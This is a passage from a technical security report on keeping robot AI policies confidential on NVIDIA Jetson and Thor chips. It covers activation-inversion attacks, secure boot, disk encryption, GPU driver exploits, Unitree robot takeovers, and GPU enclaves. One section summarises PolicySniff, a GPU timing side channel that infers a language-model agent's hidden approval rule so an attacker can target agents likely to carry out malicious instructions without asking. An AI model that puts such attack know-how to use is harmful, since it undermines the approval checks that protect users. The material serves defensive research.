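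An owner who controls the software can widen that range by feeding the policy stored or simulated images. At four steps per second, one robot could process about 345,000 images a day. Saving a single layer's activations for all of them would take about 1.1 TB, compared with 6 GB for the complete weights. Copying the policy from its activations therefore makes sense only when the thief can't get the weights, and even then the thief has to train a new model afterward.

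### Reconstructing what the robot saw

Stronger evidence that activations reveal a model's inputs comes from general vision-language models, not from robots. *Inverting the Hidden* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setup in which a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. The server never receives the image or the question. The paper tests whether the server can reconstruct them from the activations of two models, Qwen3-VL-8B (36 layers) and LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers).

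The researchers first trained separate networks on tens of thousands of public examples to turn activations back into images and text. These networks roughly reverse the model's processing steps. The attacker then refines the reconstructed image and text by running them through the model's first layers and adjusting the image and text until the activations resemble the intercepted ones. This requires the weights of those layers. In the main test, the researchers split each model about two-thirds of the way through. Averaged over both models and three collections of text, the attack recovered 99.5% of the text tokens and reproduced 95.7% of the texts exactly.

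They also moved the split to different depths, using photographs of faces for the images and short factual claims for the text:

| Model | Split after layer (counting from 0) | Image quality (PSNR) | Text tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 21.7 dB | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23 | 19.2 dB | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35 | 17.7 dB | 91.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 21.2 dB | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20 | 19.2 dB | 99.6% |
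| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31 | 18.6 dB | 96.8% |

PSNR measures how close the reconstructed pixels are to the originals. At 20 dB, a typical pixel is off by 10% of the full brightness range. The images in this experiment are therefore far from exact, and the refinement step hardly improved their edges. They still preserve the layout, the colours and much of each face's appearance.

The researchers also tested what the activations reveal about a person without reconstructing the face. They trained simple classifiers to detect ten attributes, including glasses, a smile and hair colour. The classifiers' balanced accuracy averaged between 77% and 83% at every model depth tested, compared with 50% for guessing. Activations from deeper in the model reveal only slightly less about the person.

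Robot policies often contain a model of this kind. The policies that Jeon and colleagues shortened have a vision-language part that processes the images and the instruction, and an action part that works out the movement over several passes. Each pass uses the same stored results from the vision-language part, so the software can keep them in memory until the last pass. An attacker may therefore have more time to copy these activations than to copy a tensor that the next layer overwrites. These experiments did not test whether reconstruction works as well on a policy trained for robot control.

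An attacker without the weights may still learn a good deal. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) tested an attack that reconstructs an image without using the model's weights, relying on a decoder that the attacker prepares with similar images. Some models turn image patches into tokens almost directly, and the attack recovered readable text from those tokens. Others first pass the image through a vision encoder, a network that summarises its content, and their tokens revealed only a localised region. A robot that reads labels or screens would therefore be more exposed with the first kind of model.

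*CapRecover* (2025) connects leaked image features to a language model, which produces a written description of the scene, so the attacker may not need a picture. *CapRecover* also proposes adding a little noise to the features as a defence. This can help when features leave the device, but a privileged attacker on the robot can copy them before the software adds the noise.

Some activations reveal who is using the robot. Gong and colleagues describe a surgical model whose internal representations were adapted to individual surgeons, and other researchers could identify a surgeon's style and skill from them. The other privacy risks Gong and colleagues list inside the model are leaks of training data and user preferences. They don't list reconstruction of camera images, which suggests that researchers have hardly studied it on robots.

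### Learning from timing alone

Some information leaks even if an attacker can't read any of the model's memory. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out a hidden setting of a language-model agent, a program that uses tools such as email or files on a user's behalf. The setting determined whether the agent should ask before taking a consequential action. (The "policy" in the title is this approval rule, not a robot's policy model.) Knowing the rule could help an attacker choose agents likely to carry out a malicious instruction without asking.

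The attacker's program shares a GPU with the agent and repeatedly times a tiny computation of its own. This computation takes longer while the agent is busy because the GPU switches between the two programs. The agent's model is a mixture of experts, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The approval rule affects the agent's activations, and these determine which experts run. The agent's software ran each chosen expert separately, so the two settings led to slightly different running times.

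In the main test, the attacker identified the correct setting with a balanced accuracy of 94.17%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.82% on tasks where both settings led to the same decision, so the agent's behaviour on those tasks would not have revealed the setting.

The attack needed very favourable conditions. It ran on an NVIDIA A100, a discrete data-centre GPU, and no third program was using the same part of it. The attacker knew both candidate settings, the exact tasks and the order of the requests, and had measured both settings on the same GPU beforehand. The constant timing measurements also raised the agent's median time per request from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. With longer pauses between measurements, the time fell to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy dropped to 62.5%.

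A slowdown like that would be hard to miss on a robot, because a control step of 250 milliseconds would take about 750. Many policies also use all their weights at every step, so they lack the variation in experts that the attack measured. The experiment did not recover weights, camera images or individual activations. A privileged attacker would not need this method, because the kernel can read the approval rule directly.

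An ordinary program is a more plausible attacker, because the attack requires a shared GPU and a robot's programs often share one. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work that used the same timing method to identify a neural network's architecture, with a score of 94.4% on a scale that counts both missed and mistaken identifications. Knowing the architecture would help someone who has only fragments of activations work out which layer they came from. The closest parallel to the approval setting would be a robot with a language model that plans its tasks and sometimes asks a person for permission.

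Running the programs in separate GPU instances can help. The timing program detected no activity from the agent when the researchers moved it to a different isolated instance of the A100. Thor can also divide its GPU into instances, but that separation would need to be tested too. The boundary doesn't block every signal, because in another experiment a program deliberately sent data to a neighbouring instance by varying the board's power use. Someone who has the robot could also try to measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

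An enclave that hides the contents of memory doesn't necessarily hide how long a computation takes. For the approval setting, Fu and colleagues tested a simpler remedy. They removed the rule from the model's instructions and had a separate trusted program apply it to each action the model proposed. The attacker's accuracy fell from 95.83% to 37.5%, counting cases where the attack gave no answer as errors. A robot maker could likewise check permissions in a controller outside the policy, if the controller can predict what a proposed movement will do.

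## First view: secure the whole device and trust its own software

An attacker usually needs control of the kernel to read a policy's memory on a Jetson. A robot maker can therefore leave the GPU as it is and focus on keeping attackers out of the kernel. NVIDIA documents this approach for Jetson modules. The robot starts only software that its maker has signed, the disk can't be read outside the robot, and outsiders get no administrator login. The kernel can still read every weight and activation, but it is the maker's own and has no code for copying the model.

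This approach works on chips that makers can buy today, and the policy runs at full speed because the GPU computes as usual. Makers also need most of these protections for safety. Someone who controls the kernel can usually command the motors too, and hiding the policy in an enclave wouldn't prevent that by itself. If a maker has to keep intruders out of the kernel anyway, protecting the model this way requires little extra.

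### From the fuses to the kernel

The protection starts with fuses, bits on the chip that the robot maker can change from 0 to 1 but never back. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains that on Thor the maker burns a single fingerprint into these fuses, covering up to 16 public keys. When the robot powers on, it first runs the BootROM, a program built permanently into the chip. The BootROM checks the keys against the fingerprint, then uses them to check the signature on the next piece of startup software. Each stage checks the one after it, up to UEFI, the program that starts Linux. One of the fuses blocks most later changes to the others, so an attacker can't simply add a new key.

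The fused keys cover only the software up to UEFI. For the kernel, the maker needs a second set of keys, which UEFI stores in lists of permitted and forbidden signers. NVIDIA's *Security Keys List* also includes a key for kernel modules, pieces of code such as drivers that Linux can load while it is running. The kernel checks their signatures only if the maker turns that check on. The list has no key for ordinary Linux programs, including the one that runs the policy. A maker can protect those with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block against a known fingerprint when the system reads it.

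An attacker might also install an old version of the maker's software that has a valid signature and a known flaw. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes a defence that compares the software's version number with a number stored in the fuses that can only increase. If the fuses hold version 3, the robot rejects version 2.

Signing keys can leak too. The maker can revoke the first 15 of Thor's 16 keys and the first two of Orin's three, but not the last key on either. Until a key is revoked, the chip accepts software signed with it, so a thief with a leaked key could sign startup software that boots a kernel that copies the model.

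The robot also stores secret keys, such as the one for its disk, in the encrypted key blob, a small file that NVIDIA's *EKB* describes. The key to this file comes from another fuse, which software can't read. During startup, Thor derives further keys from it and puts them in its encryption hardware, where OP-TEE can use them without reading them. OP-TEE then decrypts the blob, and its contents are unencrypted only in the secure world.

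None of this protects the robot until the maker sets it up. If the maker hasn't burned the fuse key, OP-TEE opens the blob with a hard-coded test key. NVIDIA also supplies default keys for signing trusted applications and updates, and warns makers to replace them in products. An attacker who obtained the default keys could sign software that a robot still using them would accept.

A maker also needs to close the device's debug ports. Orin has a fuse called ArmJtagDisable, which, judging by its name, turns off the JTAG port. Thor's reference list of fuses doesn't include one with that name, so a maker would have to find out how to close the port there.

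### Where an encrypted model file becomes plain

Suppose a developer stores the 6 GB policy from the earlier example on an encrypted disk. According to NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption Concepts*, the robot unlocks the disk without anyone entering a password. A trusted application in OP-TEE produces the passphrase by combining a key from the blob with the chip's unique number and the disk's identifier. If the disk were moved to another robot, the application there would produce a different passphrase and the disk would stay locked.

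A small Linux program collects the passphrase and passes it to the standard Linux tool for encrypted disks. The program then sends the trusted application a command not to release the passphrase again until the robot restarts. The passphrase unlocks the key that encrypts the disk, which goes into the Linux kernel.

From then on, the kernel decrypts data whenever a program reads it, so any program with permission to open the model file gets the decrypted version. Disk encryption protects the data on a robot that is switched off or on a disk that someone has removed. NVIDIA warns that it can't protect against an attacker who takes over a flawed background process or steals a login.

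The developer can also encrypt the model file itself, so that it stays encrypted until the policy's program loads it. The program then decrypts the file in its own memory or asks a trusted application to do so. With OP-TEE's default 80 MB, a trusted application would have to decrypt the 6 GB in pieces and return each piece to Linux. The extra encryption therefore delays the moment when the file becomes plain:

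| Stage | Disk encryption only | Disk encryption and an encrypted model file |
|---|---|---|
| Robot switched off | Encrypted | Encrypted twice |
| Robot running, program opens the file | Plain | Encrypted once |
| Program prepares the model for the GPU | Plain | Plain |
| GPU runs the policy | Plain | Plain |

Thistle, which offers security software for devices, describes a way to reduce this exposure. A trusted application decrypts the model into a reserved part of memory, and a kernel module lets only programs with a valid signature read it. This stops an ordinary program from taking the model. But the module is part of the kernel, and Thistle warns that a privileged attacker can bypass the signature check unless the maker also locks down the rest of the system. The program that runs the policy may also copy the weights into other memory for the GPU, where the module no longer protects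 them.

Disk encryption hasn't always been easy to set up on Thor. In *Flash Thor with disk encryption (missing partition table file in BSP)*, a developer reported that release 38.2.1 of NVIDIA's Linux software was missing a file required by NVIDIA's instructions. That is a packaging problem rather than a flaw in the encryption, and NVIDIA may have fixed it since.

### NVIDIA's advice to developers

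Developers have asked NVIDIA several times how to protect a model on a Jetson. In *Locking a deepstream application, and tensorrt weights for a specific hardware*, a developer wanted to stop thieves from copying a program and its weights to other boards, and suggested having the program check the board's serial number. The respondent said this wasn't completely safe, and that NVIDIA's "official solution" was to encrypt the model using secure boot plus Trusty, a secure-world operating system. The respondent also warned that this was "complex work".

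In *How to protect source code in an application on Jetson Xavier NX?*, Nguyen wanted to hide source code from customers. A respondent recommended disk encryption, along with fused keys for signing and encrypting the startup software. In *How to secure code and model weights on external access*, deepd asked how to keep outside evaluators of an Orin device from getting the code and weights. A respondent asked whether deepd had tried disk encryption and pointed to NVIDIA's security guide.

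Disk encryption helps protect the model against theft, but it isn't enough to protect it from customers and evaluators, who use the robot while its disk is unlocked. The maker would also have to give them accounts that can't read the model file or gain administrator rights.

Other replies concern the model file itself. NVIDIA's TensorRT software converts a neural network into an engine file that runs on a particular kind of GPU. In *How to add the encryption and decryption model part of the program*, RayZhang asked how to encrypt such a file for DeepStream, NVIDIA's video-analysis toolkit. The advice was to change the function that loads the file so that it decrypts the contents just before TensorRT uses them. A reply in *Nvinfer use model from memory over path* explained that TensorRT can load an engine from memory, so the program doesn't have to save a decrypted copy to disk.

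Converting a model into an engine file doesn't protect it. In *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, NVIDIA warns that someone may be able to reverse-engineer the original model from the engine file, even if the developer encrypted the original, and makes developers responsible for keeping their models confidential. The warning is for TensorRT-RTX, which is separate from the standard TensorRT in Jetson's software, but it probably applies to both because the GPU needs the weights in either case. A thief with the same type of Jetson may not need to reverse-engineer the file, because an unencrypted engine could run on it unchanged.

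### GPU drivers as a way into the kernel

Secure boot checks the kernel when the robot starts, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from exploiting a flaw in the kernel while the robot is running. GPU drivers are an attractive target because they run with the kernel's privileges and many ordinary programs have to use them.

In *PhantomMap*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs. Normally, when a program first uses a block of memory, the kernel chooses a physical block and adds it to the program's page table in one step. The Mali driver reserves the physical blocks first and maps them later, when the program asks. In between, an attacker who exploits another memory bug can change the driver's record of which blocks to map. The driver doesn't check whether the blocks belong to the GPU, so it can give the attacker's program access to the kernel's memory, including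 its code.

Hu and colleagues built 15 working attacks from 13 known kernel flaws. They assumed the attacker was an ordinary user on an Android device with the common kernel defences turned on. The technique needs an existing flaw, which it makes more powerful. Manufacturers had already fixed the flaws used in the attacks. The researchers also changed the driver to map only memory that belongs to the GPU, which slowed a Pixel 6 phone by an average of 0.56% and a Pixel 7 by 0.34%.

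PhantomMap doesn't apply directly to Jetson, whose NVIDIA GPU uses a different driver. It matters more for robots with Mali GPUs, which device makers also use in embedded systems, but the only real devices tested were phones. On any robot, though, an attacker can likewise alter a correctly signed kernel after startup, and secure boot won't detect the change until the next restart, if at all.

GPUBreach attacks a discrete NVIDIA card. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that it uses Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips where repeatedly accessing some cells can change bits in neighbouring ones. GPUBreach changes bits in the GPU's page tables, which gives the attacker access to the rest of the card's memory. It then exploits flaws in the GPU driver to take over the whole computer. The attack takes less than 20 seconds on an RTX A6000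 workstation card.

The attack works even when an IOMMU restricts which parts of main memory the card can reach, because the flawed driver runs inside the operating system. The researchers also used it to change a single instruction in an NVIDIA library, which reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to roughly zero with almost no effect on their speed. On a robot, a change like that would be a safety problem even if nobody stole the model.

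It isn't clear how much of GPUBreach would work on a Jetson. The researchers found the driver flaw on other NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions, but the university's account doesn't mention Jetson. Thor's GPU shares the robot's main memory, so an attacker would first need to show that Rowhammer works on those memory chips. Jetson's memory encryption would probably make precise changes harder, because one flipped bit would scramble a whole 16-byte block. An attacker who found a similar driver flaw that didn't depend on Rowhammer could avoid both problems.

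### Robots that researchers have taken over

In practice, researchers have taken over commercial robots through much simpler flaws. One of the best-known cases is UniPwn, which Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. It affected the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum reported in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* that UniPwn was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid platform that the magazine knew of.

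The cause was a feature that lets owners set up the robot's Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) in the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could disguise commands as Wi-Fi settings and make the robot run them as root, the Linux account with full administrator rights. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI* that the keys needed for the attack were the same on every unit. The researchers who discovered UniPwn warned that one infected robot could find and infect others nearby.

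Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called the security architecture of Unitree's G1 the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) rated it B+, partly because one layer of its encryption was tied to the robot's hardware and resisted more than 500 attempts to undo it. This supports the case for hardware-bound keys. But an intruder with root access to a running robot can often take the data after the robot has decrypted it.

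In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to get root access to the education version of the G1. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian-language report, says that he reproduced the flaws on four robots. One attack came through the network. The other started over Bluetooth without pairing, but required a secret key, which Unitree's cloud service would give out without checking that the account holder owned the robot. Both attacks gave him control of the computer that runs the camera, speakers and motors. He also showed that one robot could automatically attack another in the same room.

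Unitree fixed the cloud service in July. According to Хакер, it had also prepared patches for most of the flaws but hadn't said whether the robot's public firmware included them. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not find a confirmed fixed version either. It also reported that owners could still get their robots' keys through their own accounts, which matters if the owner is the person trying to copy the model. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* reported that nobody had confirmed whether the flaws affected other Unitree robots.

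Unitree appears often in this research, but other companies have similar problems. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a robot dog with an open administration panel and Shark vacuum cleaners that could send commands to one another. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) found large differences in security between makers, so Unitree's record doesn't show how a carefully secured Jetson robot would fare.

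These demonstrations gave researchers control of the robots, but copying a policy would take further work. If the policy runs on a second onboard computer, the intruder has to break into that one too. If it runs on the compromised computer, root access is usually enough to copy its files or attach a debugger, unless the maker has restricted what root can do.

### How a maker can make takeovers harder

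A maker can start by removing services the robot doesn't need. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* reports 22 services on the G1, and each one that accepts data from outside could contain a flaw. Bluetooth setup, for example, could turn off once the robot is connected to Wi-Fi and stay off until someone presses a button.

The maker can also limit what an intruder can do with root access. Thistle recommends a Linux setting that stops even root from reading the kernel's memory and another that stops debuggers from attaching to programs. It combines these with secure boot, mandatory signatures for kernel modules and dm-verity. On a robot configured this way, an intruder with root access usually also needs a kernel flaw to read the running policy. PhantomMap and Ubuntu's fixes for Tegra drivers show that such flaws exist, but needing one makes the attack harder.

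Updates fix flaws after someone finds them. NVIDIA distributes JetPack 7.2.2, a release of its Jetson software, through the ordinary Ubuntu update tools, and rollback protection can stop attackers from reinstalling older versions. Robot makers still have to test each update and deliver it to customers, and the G1 case shows that even finding out which version is safe can be hard.

Updates protect the people around a robot better than they protect the model. To spy on a particular home, an attacker has to break into the robot in that home, and an update can prevent this. But every robot with the same policy has the same weights, so a thief can copy them from any robot that has missed its updates. Fixing the flaw on the other robots afterwards doesn't undo the theft.

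A hypervisor beneath Linux could protect the policy's memory and the kernel's code even from an attacker who controls the kernel. NVIDIA's software for Thor includes Hafnium, which runs in the secure world beneath OP-TEE and separates programs there. Hafnium doesn't provide this protection because it doesn't sit beneath the Linux system that runs the policy.

The hypervisor would also have to control the GPU. Hu and colleagues assumed that their attacker might face existing defences that protect the kernel's code from outside Linux. PhantomMap can get past these defences because they monitor only the processor, and the GPU makes the changes. On most production devices with Mali GPUs, the system's separate address-translation unit doesn't restrict the GPU, so the GPU can reach all of main memory. A hypervisor that leaves the GPU unrestricted therefore can't reliably protect the policy, or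 even the kernel.

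## Second view: what an enclave around an integrated GPU would require

Securing the whole device protects the policy only until someone breaks into the kernel. A robot uses only part of Linux's tens of millions of lines of source code, but all of that part runs with full privileges, so a flaw in any driver can expose the model. Patching doesn't help when the attacker is the robot's owner, who may have good reasons to want administrator rights. With an enclave around the GPU, a maker could give the owner those rights and still keep the weights secret, because the hardware would prevent the kernel from accessing the GPU's computations.

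Chip designers already know how to build an enclave on a CPU. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) found that most designs for GPU enclaves start from a CPU enclave and use it to protect the GPU driver. The harder part is ensuring that the GPU accepts commands only from that driver.

### The requirements, one attack at a time

The example policy has 6 GB of weights, and each layer produces a 3 MiB tensor. The first step is to put both the weights and the tensors in memory that the processor's ordinary software can't access. A filter that the kernel can't configure rejects every request from that software, whatever the page tables allow. It also has to reject requests from other devices, or the kernel could have the network interface read the weights and send them away.

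The filter must let the GPU access the protected memory, which gives the attacker another route to the weights. A driver starts work on a GPU by writing to its command registers. If the kernel can write to them, it can make the GPU copy the weights into ordinary memory. So whenever the GPU can access the protected memory, only the enclave's own driver may control those registers. Debugging features must also be off, since they can be used to inspect or stop the GPU.

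An attacker who can't issue commands can still try to redirect them. Commands use virtual addresses, which the GPU's page tables map to physical memory. By changing 768 entries just before a layer finishes, the kernel could make the GPU write the whole output tensor into ordinary memory. The enclave therefore needs page tables that the kernel can't alter.

GPUs also contain small processors that schedule work and manage memory. These run firmware, which the driver often supplies at startup. Altered firmware could copy the weights out even without a command from the enclave's driver, so the GPU has to verify the manufacturer's signature before running any firmware. It should also reject old versions with known flaws.

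When the policy finishes a step, pieces of its activations remain in the GPU's registers, local memory and caches. The next program might read them, as the listening program did in Trail of Bits' test. A mechanism that the kernel can't bypass has to clear all three before the GPU accepts ordinary work. The weights can stay where they are, because the filter still protects them.

The enclave has to receive camera images and send out motor commands. If Linux handles both, the kernel can read or replace the images, or change the commands after they leave the enclave. Preventing this requires a protected path from the camera to the enclave and from the enclave to the motor controllers. A developer who only wants to hide the weights could leave out these protected paths, although an attacker could then feed the policy chosen images and train an imitation on its outputs.

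The developer also needs to know that a particular robot has all these protections before sending it the model. An attacker could write software that imitates an enclave, or combine a genuine processor enclave with a GPU in debugging mode. Attestation stops this only if it covers the processor and the GPU together, including their firmware and settings.

The weights have to stay encrypted until that check succeeds, or the attacker can copy the model file and ignore the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and an AI developer, describes how to release the decryption key. The enclave includes a temporary public key in its attestation report. A key server checks the report and uses that public key to encrypt the decryption key, so the kernel can pass the reply along but can't read it.

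If the threat model includes physical attacks, the chip also has to encrypt main memory and detect changes to it. Encryption prevents an attacker who taps the memory lines from reading the data. Integrity protection guards against changes to a program in memory, and replay protection guards against an attacker putting back an old page-table entry.

### How NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs meet them

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs meet most of these requirements with help from the server's processor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. Both technologies create a confidential virtual machine, an enclave large enough for a complete operating system. The GPU driver and the model's program run inside it. In this mode, the hypervisor gives the virtual machine exclusive use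 of whole GPUs.

NVIDIA has published only an outline of what happens inside the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out some of the details by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers, recording the drivers' exchanges with an H100 (a Hopper GPU), and comparing the results with the company's patents.

Most of the H100's memory becomes a protected region. Once one of the GPU's computing units has accessed this region, the hardware blocks that unit from all other memory. Data can leave only through separate circuits, such as the copy engines, which encrypt it. Even a malicious GPU program therefore can't directly write the weights to memory that the hypervisor can read.

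A firewall hides most of the GPU's registers from the rest of the server. To test it, Gu and colleagues read the 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 locations still returned a value, and nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all of them do. The company has said some registers must stay open so administrators can manage the GPU.

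The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that both can reach and the hypervisor can read. The sender encrypts the data with AES-GCM, a method that also produces a tag for detecting changes. Each side keeps its own count of messages and uses it in the encryption, so a replayed message fails the check. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for an H100, 32 of which belong to the copy engines.

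These protections start in a fixed order:

1. The GPU's security processors check NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware and start it.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a secret, from which they derive the session keys.
3. A verifier in the virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU, with 64 records of its firmware and settings, and compares them with NVIDIA's reference values.
4. If everything matches, the virtual machine can let CUDA programs run.

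When a program releases memory, a security processor in the GPU erases it on signed instructions from the driver. In confidential mode, the GPU also disables its JTAG port and the performance counters that could reveal what a program is doing. NVIDIA's design is meant to stop attackers who attach a probe to the PCIe link or the server's memory lines. It doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks or guarantee that the GPU will stay available.

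Gu and colleagues still found weaknesses. Some information about the driver's calls to the GPU crosses the bounce buffer unencrypted, and an attacker on the host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop calls. The time a large transfer takes can give some indication of its size. The signals that indicate when the GPU has finished erasing memory are also unprotected. The researchers reported all this to NVIDIA. They didn't extract any weights or activations, but they also couldn't inspect the closed parts of CUDA that handle most of that data.

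One objection to this arrangement is that a confidential virtual machine usually contains its own copy of Linux, and anyone who breaks into that copy can read the model. The trusted computing base still includes an operating system, but the developer can choose a much smaller one, without Bluetooth setup, camera drivers or an administrator login. Attestation shows whether the robot or server is running exactly that version.

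### What the protection costs

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of confidential computing on an HGX B300, a server with Blackwell GPUs. The server ran Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters, and handled 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Turning on confidential computing lowered output per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5%. Attestation normally happens once at startup, so it doesn't slow individual requests.

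If a robot's 250-millisecond cycle lost 7.5% of its speed, it would take about 270 milliseconds. That might be acceptable, but a robot could slow down more or less than a server does. NVIDIA explains that the secure procedure for starting GPU work slows small jobs most, and a policy that handles one set of images at a time tends to produce small jobs. But part of the server's slowdown comes from encrypting transfers between the processor and the GPU, which an integrated GPU wouldn't need to do.

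### What changes when the memory is shared

On a chip like Thor, the enclave could decrypt the weights once into protected memory, and the GPU could use them there. Because the GPU is on the same chip as the CPU, the enclave wouldn't need a bounce buffer or session keys for an external link, and nobody could tap such a link or swap the GPU. Attestation could also be simpler, because one security processor could sign a report about both the CPU and the GPU. On a server, the developer has to check separate evidence from the CPU's maker and from NVIDIA.

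TDISP, the protocol for attaching a separate device to a processor enclave, would also matter less. On servers, it is meant to replace bounce buffers with direct, encrypted access, but the software isn't finished. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained its first support for the necessary link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs were still using bounce buffers at the time.

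Memory is harder to protect when the GPU and processor share a chip. The H100's firewall guards the link to the processor. On Thor, the filter would have to check every memory request from the processor, the GPU and many other devices without slowing the GPU down. Thor's GPU can also use the processor's ordinary page tables, and an enclave would have to disable this feature or take control of it.

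The H100's memory chips share a package with the GPU, so the connections between them are very hard to tap. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model doesn't cover attackers who open the package to tap them. A robot's main memory is easier to reach, so a robot chip can't rely on packaging to protect it.

The enclave would need integrity protection as well as encryption, and integrity protection takes up memory and slows reads. If the chip stored an 8-byte checksum for every 64 bytes of data, the 6 GB of weights would need another 750 MB. If the GPU had to fetch all the checksums too, reading the weights once at Thor's full memory speed would take about 25 milliseconds instead of 22. Protection against replay would add counters. A designer could leave out the checksums and counters if the enclave only had to stop a privileged attacker.

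Robots also share their GPUs among tasks more than confidential servers do. A maker could put mapping and object detection in the enclave with the policy, but that would add code that has to be trusted. Or the GPU could switch between enclave work and ordinary work, clearing its internal stores each time, which would raise the same deadline problem as AMD's protective mode.

### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

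Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is a standard way to provide some of this. It adds a realm world and a root world to TrustZone's normal and secure worlds. The realm world holds confidential virtual machines, called realms. The root world holds the Monitor, a small piece of firmware that controls the boundaries between the worlds.

Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, set out which memory each world can access:

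| Software running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hardware enforces this with a granule protection check. A granule is a block of physical memory, often 4 kilobytes, and the Monitor records which world owns each one. Because the Monitor can reassign granules while the system runs, a realm can be much larger than the fixed area that TrustZone systems usually reserve. The 6 GB policy would fit in a realm if the robot had enough memory.

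The normal-world hypervisor gives each realm memory and processor time but can't read the realm's contents. A second piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, handles requests between the hypervisor and the realms. It also produces attestation reports, whereas Wang and Oswald note that TrustZone lacks remote attestation. Abdollahi and colleagues consider both pieces of firmware trustworthy because they are small, and other researchers have formally verified parts of the Realm Management Monitor's design or code.

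Abdollahi and colleagues tried this with eight models, the largest of which was a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. A device downloads a public realm image that contains the software but no model. The realm starts, connects to the developer and sends an attestation report. If the report is correct, the developer sends back the model. Inputs and answers still pass through a folder shared with a normal-world program, so this design protects the weights but not the camera images.

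The realm executed at most 22% more instructions than an ordinary virtual machine doing the same work. No CCA hardware existed at the time, so the researchers counted instructions in Arm's simulator, which doesn't accurately model caches or timing. The 22% is therefore a rough estimate of CCA's overhead. It doesn't predict how fast a protected GPU would be, because the models ran only on the CPU.

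To use a GPU, a realm needs device assignment, which lets it check a device and then give that device access to its memory. Arm added the requirements for this in November 2023, according to the revision history of its specification for building systems with the Realm Management Extension (RME), CCA's hardware component (Arm, 2025). The requirements cover separate devices on a PCIe link and "integrated endpoints", which sit inside the chip but look like PCIe devices to software. Being on the same chip as the processor therefore doesn't rule a GPU out.

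In December 2025, Arm added coherent device assignment, which covers devices that share cached data with the processor, as Thor's GPU does. It also covers CXL, a link for server accelerators and memory. Thor had gone on sale months earlier, so the addition is more relevant to the next generation of robot chips.

Even with device assignment, CCA wouldn't meet the whole list by itself. It controls what can access a realm's memory, but the GPU's designer still has to verify the firmware, protect the command registers and clear the GPU between jobs. Researchers have tried to add some of these protections in StrongBox, CAGE and ASGARD, three prototypes for Arm chips.

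### Which robot chips have it

Thor's Neoverse V3AE processor cores support CCA, but that alone doesn't make CCA available on Thor. In *How to Modify RME Register Values and the LEGACYTZEN Signal*, a thread on Arm's forum, a developer reported that the register showing whether Thor supports the Realm Management Extension read 0, meaning no support.

According to the reply on Arm's forum, the chip's memory system has to support realms too. The chip maker uses the LEGACYTZEN signal to indicate to the processor whether it does. If the memory hardware lacks the feature, no software update can add it. NVIDIA may have built support into Thor's memory system and left it switched off, or may never have included it. The developer also asked NVIDIA, the only company that can settle the question.

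The other parts must also be present. Arm's reference-design document *Realm Management Extension (RME)* requires a separate hardware security module as the starting point for trust. Firmware is probably a smaller obstacle, because the widely used open-source Trusted Firmware-A has supported the extension since version 2.6, according to its own document, also titled *Realm Management Extension (RME)*.

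CCA needs the Realm Management Extension, which is part of Armv9. Orin's processor cores belong to the older Armv8 generation, so an update can't add CCA. Newer cores don't guarantee CCA either. According to a reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, NVIDIA's Grace server processor lacks it because the company didn't want to delay the product and finalized the design before Arm had fully ratified the architecture.

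As of late 2026, neither of NVIDIA's main robot chips offers CCA to developers, as far as the public evidence shows. It is less clear whether other makers' robot chips do. A product sheet that lists Armv9 cores isn't enough to show that a chip offers CCA, because the maker must also have built the memory system for realms and enabled the feature. The GPU also needs device assignment.

### A precedent in protected video

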